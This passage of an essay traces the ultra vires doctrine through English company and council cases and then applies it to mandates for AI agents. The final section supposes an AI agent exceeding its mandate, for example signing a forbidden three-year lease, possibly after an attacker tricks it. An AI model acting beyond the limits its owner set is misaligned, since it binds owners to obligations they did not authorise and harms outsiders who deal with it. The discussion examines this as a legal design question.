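The objects clause could also bring a company to an end. The German Date Coffee Company's purpose was to acquire and use a German patent for making a coffee substitute from dates. The German authorities refused to grant the patent, but the company bought a Swedish one and opened a factory in Hamburg, where it made date coffee without patent protection. It could pay its debts, and most of the remaining shareholders wanted to carry on, but two shareholders asked for it to be wound up. In *Re German Date Coffee Co* (1882), the Court of Appeal agreed with them because they had invested in a business with a German patent, and that business had become impossible.

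Most companies have no end date, so this was an unusual case of a limit on scope that also limited duration. Someone still had to notice that the purpose had failed and go to court. An AI agent's mandate could also say that it ends if its purpose fails. If an owner tells an agent to sell umbrellas at a summer festival and the organisers cancel the festival, the agent might look for somewhere else to sell them unless the mandate says that cancellation ends the job.

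### How founders wrote the limit away

A company could lose a valuable contract because its objects clause was too narrow, and adding a line to the memorandum cost almost nothing. Founders' lawyers therefore began to list every business a company might conceivably enter, together with powers to borrow, invest and guarantee other people's debts. Clauses that were too narrow also became easier to correct. From 1890 a company could alter its objects with a court's permission, and from 1948 it could usually do so without it.

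Judges resisted the long lists by identifying a company's main object and treating the other items as ways to pursue it. On that reading, a rubber company with the power to buy shares could do so only to help its rubber business. Lawyers responded by adding a final clause under which every item was a separate object and none was subordinate to another.

The House of Lords considered such a clause in *Cotman v Brougham* (1918). The Essequibo Rubber and Tobacco Estates company had underwritten a share issue by an oil company, agreeing to take any shares the public did not buy. After both companies failed, Essequibo's liquidator argued that a rubber company had no power to do this and so owed nothing on the shares. The Lords held that the final clause was effective and that Essequibo was liable. They disliked the practice, and Lord Wrenbury complained that companies used the memorandum to bury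 their real objects "beneath a mass of words". But the registrar had accepted the memorandum, and the Companies Act made that acceptance conclusive.

The decision left shareholders with some protection. Lord Parker explained that whether a contract binds a company is a different question from whether the company's main purpose has failed. A shareholder in a business like German Date Coffee could therefore still ask a court to close it, however long its list of objects was.

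Even a long list could leave something out, so some lawyers drafted clauses that let directors fill the gaps. *Bell Houses Ltd v City Wall Properties Ltd* (1966), a Court of Appeal case, concerned a company that mainly developed housing estates. Its chairman, Randal Bell, controlled the company, and the board had formally left him to run it. Bell learned that another developer, City Wall, needed £1 million of short-term finance, and he introduced it to a lender he knew from his own projects. Bell Houses then claimed a £20,000 fee, which City Wall refused to pay.

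The trial was due to start on Monday 28 June 1965. On the Friday before, City Wall's barrister announced a new defence, that Bell Houses had no power under its objects clause to arrange finance for others and any agreement was therefore void. The trial judge accepted this and dismissed the claim, so a rule meant to protect Bell Houses' investors and lenders gave a customer a way to avoid paying the company.

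The Court of Appeal reversed the decision. Bell Houses' memorandum allowed it to carry on any other business that the directors thought it could advantageously combine with its existing business. The judges held that the directors' honest opinion was enough, even if a court disagreed. Because the board had left the running of the company to Bell, the opinion that counted was in practice his. The legal scholar K. W. Wedderburn called his note on the case "The Death of Ultra Vires".

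In 1875, judges decided whether a new activity fell within a company's purposes. By 1966, a well-drafted clause left that decision to the directors who wanted to start the activity, although no court had overruled *Ashbury*. The Companies Act required founders to state the company's objects but did not say how narrow they had to be, so founders could comply and still remove nearly all of the requirement's effect. People who write their own limits can make them so broad that they constrain very little, even if breaking them would have severe consequences.

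### What void contracts cost outsiders

The remaining risk fell largely on people who did business with companies. Because anyone could inspect a memorandum, the law treated everyone as having read it, a rule called constructive notice.

*Re Jon Beauforte* (1953) shows how harsh the ultra vires doctrine could be. The company had registered as a dressmaker but switched to making veneered panels. When it failed, a fuel merchant claimed payment for coke delivered to the factory. A dressmaker could have used the same coke, but the order had come on notepaper that described the company as a panel maker. The merchant therefore knew about the panels and was legally presumed to know that the memorandum didn't allow the company to make them, so the claim was rejected.

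To avoid the loss, the merchant would have had to obtain the memorandum, read it and judge whether panels fell within the company's objects, all for one delivery of fuel. Suppliers to a company with a broad clause did not face this risk, but they could not know the clause was broad without reading it.

In 1945, a government committee chaired by Lord Cohen called the ultra vires doctrine "an illusory protection for the shareholders" and a possible trap for outsiders. It recommended giving companies all the powers of a natural person in their dealings with others. Parliament did not follow that advice at the time.

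### The reforms of 1968 and 2006

The law finally changed under pressure from Europe. A 1968 directive required member states of the European Communities to treat a company as bound by its board's acts even when those acts fell outside the company's objects. A state could make an exception if the company proved that the other party knew, or could not have been unaware, that the act was outside the objects. Publishing the objects was not enough to prove this, so constructive notice could no longer defeat a supplier's claim.

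The UK adopted a limited version when it joined the Communities in 1973 and widened it in 1989. Four sections of the Companies Act 2006 contain most of the present law:

| Section | Effect |
|---|---|
| 31 | A company's objects are unrestricted unless its articles of association, its internal rules, restrict them |
| 39 | Nobody can challenge a company's act on the ground that its constitution denied it the capacity to act |
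| 40 | When an outsider deals with the company in good faith, limits in its constitution do not reduce the directors' power to bind it |
| 171 | Directors must follow the constitution and use their powers only for the purposes for which they have them |

Section 40 gives outsiders strong protection. They do not have to ask about the directors' powers, and even knowing that an act exceeds those powers is not bad faith by itself.

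The US state of Delaware, where many large companies register, reached a similar result. Founders there can give the company's purpose as any lawful activity. If they choose a narrower purpose, contracts outside it are still valid under section 124 of the state's corporation law. But a shareholder can ask a court to stop an unauthorised act, the corporation can sue the directors or officers responsible, and the state's attorney general can ask a court to stop the unauthorised business or dissolve the corporation. A court that stops a contract may award the other party compensation for its losses, but not for the profit it expected.

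In both places the limit survives as a duty that directors owe to the company. Suppose the articles of a UK company restrict it to selling books, and a director uses its money to buy a £40,000 boat from a dealer who acts in good faith. The company has to pay the dealer but can sue the director under section 171. A shareholder can ask a court to forbid the purchase, but only before the company signs the contract. The shareholders can vote to forgive the director, whose own votes don't count.

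Parliament kept stricter rules where an outsider had less claim to protection or the purpose mattered more. If the director had sold the company his own boat, the company could normally have cancelled the deal. When a charitable company acts outside its purposes, someone who knows it is a charity can enforce the contract only if they gave full value and did not know the act was forbidden. People give to a charity because of its purpose, so they have more reason to object when it spends the money on something else.

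### Councils and their interest-rate swaps

A local council could not avoid the doctrine by writing itself a wider objects clause, because Parliament sets its powers. In the leading case, *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council and Others* (1991), Lord Templeman said in the main House of Lords speech that a council, although elected, "is not a sovereign body" and can do only what Parliament has expressly or impliedly authorised.

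Hammersmith and Fulham, a London borough, owed £390 million in March 1989. Between December 1983 and February 1989 it entered into many interest-rate swaps. In a swap, two parties agree to pay each other interest on the same imaginary sum, at different rates. Suppose a council agrees to pay a bank a variable rate on £10 million and receive a fixed 10 per cent. If the variable rate is 8 per cent for a year, the council pays £800,000, receives £1 million and gains £200,000. If the rate is 13 per cent, the council loses £300,000.

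A borrower can use a swap to make its interest costs more predictable. Lord Templeman found that this council was instead trying to forecast interest rates correctly and put the profits towards the cost of its debts, though the contracts did not oblige it to use them that way.

The district auditor, who checked the council's accounts, challenged the swaps. A lower court held that they were all unlawful, but the Court of Appeal thought some might be lawful because they were incidental to the council's functions. The House of Lords ruled that all of them were unlawful. The banks had joined the case to defend the contracts, while the council argued that all the swaps it had signed were unlawful.

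In *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v. Islington London Borough Council* (1996), a later case about the same kind of contract, the House of Lords explained part of the swaps' appeal to councils. Some swaps came with a large upfront payment, which let councils whose local taxes the government had capped raise cash outside the statutory controls, in effect getting around a limit on their resources. The banks considered councils financially secure, and everyone assumed that the swaps were within the councils' powers.

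When interest rates rose sharply in 1988 and 1989, many councils were losing money on their swaps and the banks stood to gain. The banks lost those gains after the ruling in *Hazell*. Many had also hedged their swaps with councils through matching swaps with other parties, and they still had to pay what they owed on those.

The banks still recovered some of their money, because a party to a void contract can often reclaim what it has handed over. Islington had received £2.5 million from its bank at the start and had paid back about £1.35 million, so the bank recovered the difference. But the House of Lords awarded the bank only simple interest, after deciding that the council had not held the money on trust.

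Banks could also reclaim payments from a council that had profited from a swap. A judgment published by BAILII, an online library of British and Irish law, describes a five-year swap that ended in September 1987 after both sides had done everything they promised. The council had received £384,409 more than it had paid. In 1998 the Court of Appeal let the bank recover that money because the contract had been void from the start.

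Parliament had already protected ordinary lenders from this risk. On the day of the *Hazell* judgment, the government confirmed in a written answer that a lender did not have to ask whether a council had the power to borrow, and was entitled to repayment (Hansard, *HL Deb 24 January 1991 vol 525 c16WA*). A bank that had lent a council £10 million was therefore safer than one that had signed a swap with the same council.

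Even this limit has loosened. Waller and Dorling, in *Interest rate swaps*, discuss a swap that Plymouth City Council has made since *Hazell* and ask how it could do so after that decision. One relevant change is the Localism Act 2011, which allows English councils to do anything that individuals generally may do, subject to restrictions in other laws. This power closely resembles a broad objects clause, but Parliament granted it, whereas a council that wanted to bet on interest rates in 1987 could not have widened its own powers to do so.

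### Objects clauses and mandates for AI agents

Legal scholars have borrowed from company law for AI agents, mostly to settle who should answer for an agent's acts. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) notes that a victim may be unable to tell which of many AI agents caused the harm. Corporations solved a similar problem because they have registered names and assets and can be sued. The related paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes companies called "A-corps" for AI agents, and suggests that the law may eventually have to require one for every capable agent.

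Other scholars would limit the legal capacity of the software itself. Schirmer (2019), in *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, recommends a status halfway between object and legal person. The legal theorist Gunther Teubner, in a proposal published by Oxford Law Blogs (2018), would fit each system's status to its role. An agent with legal capacity only within its role would be in much the same position as the Ashbury company.

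*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) comes closest to discussing an objects clause, because it covers a document, the AWM, that records a scope. According to the paper, it is unsettled how the recorded scope would interact with implied authority, which covers what a legal agent may do without express permission. Treating ultra vires as a precedent for AI mandates is therefore an inference from the company cases, not an established legal argument.

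Like Victorian founders, people who draft AI mandates have an incentive to word them broadly. An owner loses time whenever an agent stops because a task falls outside its mandate, and broader wording prevents that with no immediate drawback. "Run this shop, and do anything else you think would help the business" is very close to the clause in *Bell Houses*, except that the AI agent, rather than the directors, judges what would help. OpenAI's rule that every task must have a scope may therefore achieve little if users can make the scope as wide as they like, just as the duty to register objects achieved little by 1966.

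Numerical limits are less open to dispute over wording. An agent or a lawyer can argue that a café falls within "running a bookshop", but a $900 payment is plainly above a $500 cap. The owner can still raise the cap, but only by a deliberate decision.

The effect on outsiders depends on whether acts beyond the mandate bind the owner. Suppose an agent's mandate forbids leases, but it signs a three-year lease on a shop at $3,000 a month. If the lease is void, the owner can keep the shop while business is good and disown the lease if business turns bad, leaving the landlord without a tenant. If the lease is binding, the owner owes $108,000 over the three years and so has a strong reason to stop the agent from signing leases. That could be harsh on the owner if an attacker tricked the agent, but the owner is usually better placed than the landlord to prevent it. Unlike a company whose director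 exceeds the limits, the owner also can't sue the agent.

Treating acts beyond a limit as void would be fairer if outsiders could easily check the limit. The coke merchant could not reasonably have studied a memorandum for each delivery, but a shop's software can read a signed mandate in under a second. The law could let owners disown a purchase only if the seller had received the mandate and ignored it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* argues that online sellers can already verify a buyer's identity and ability to pay better than they could with a human agent. Neither check shows what the AI agent is allowed to buy, so the seller would need the mandate for that.

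An automatic check also needs terms that a program can apply, such as a price limit. A program can't reliably decide whether a purchase is incidental to running a shop. Even judges can disagree on such questions, as the Court of Appeal and the House of Lords did over whether a swap was incidental to a council's functions.
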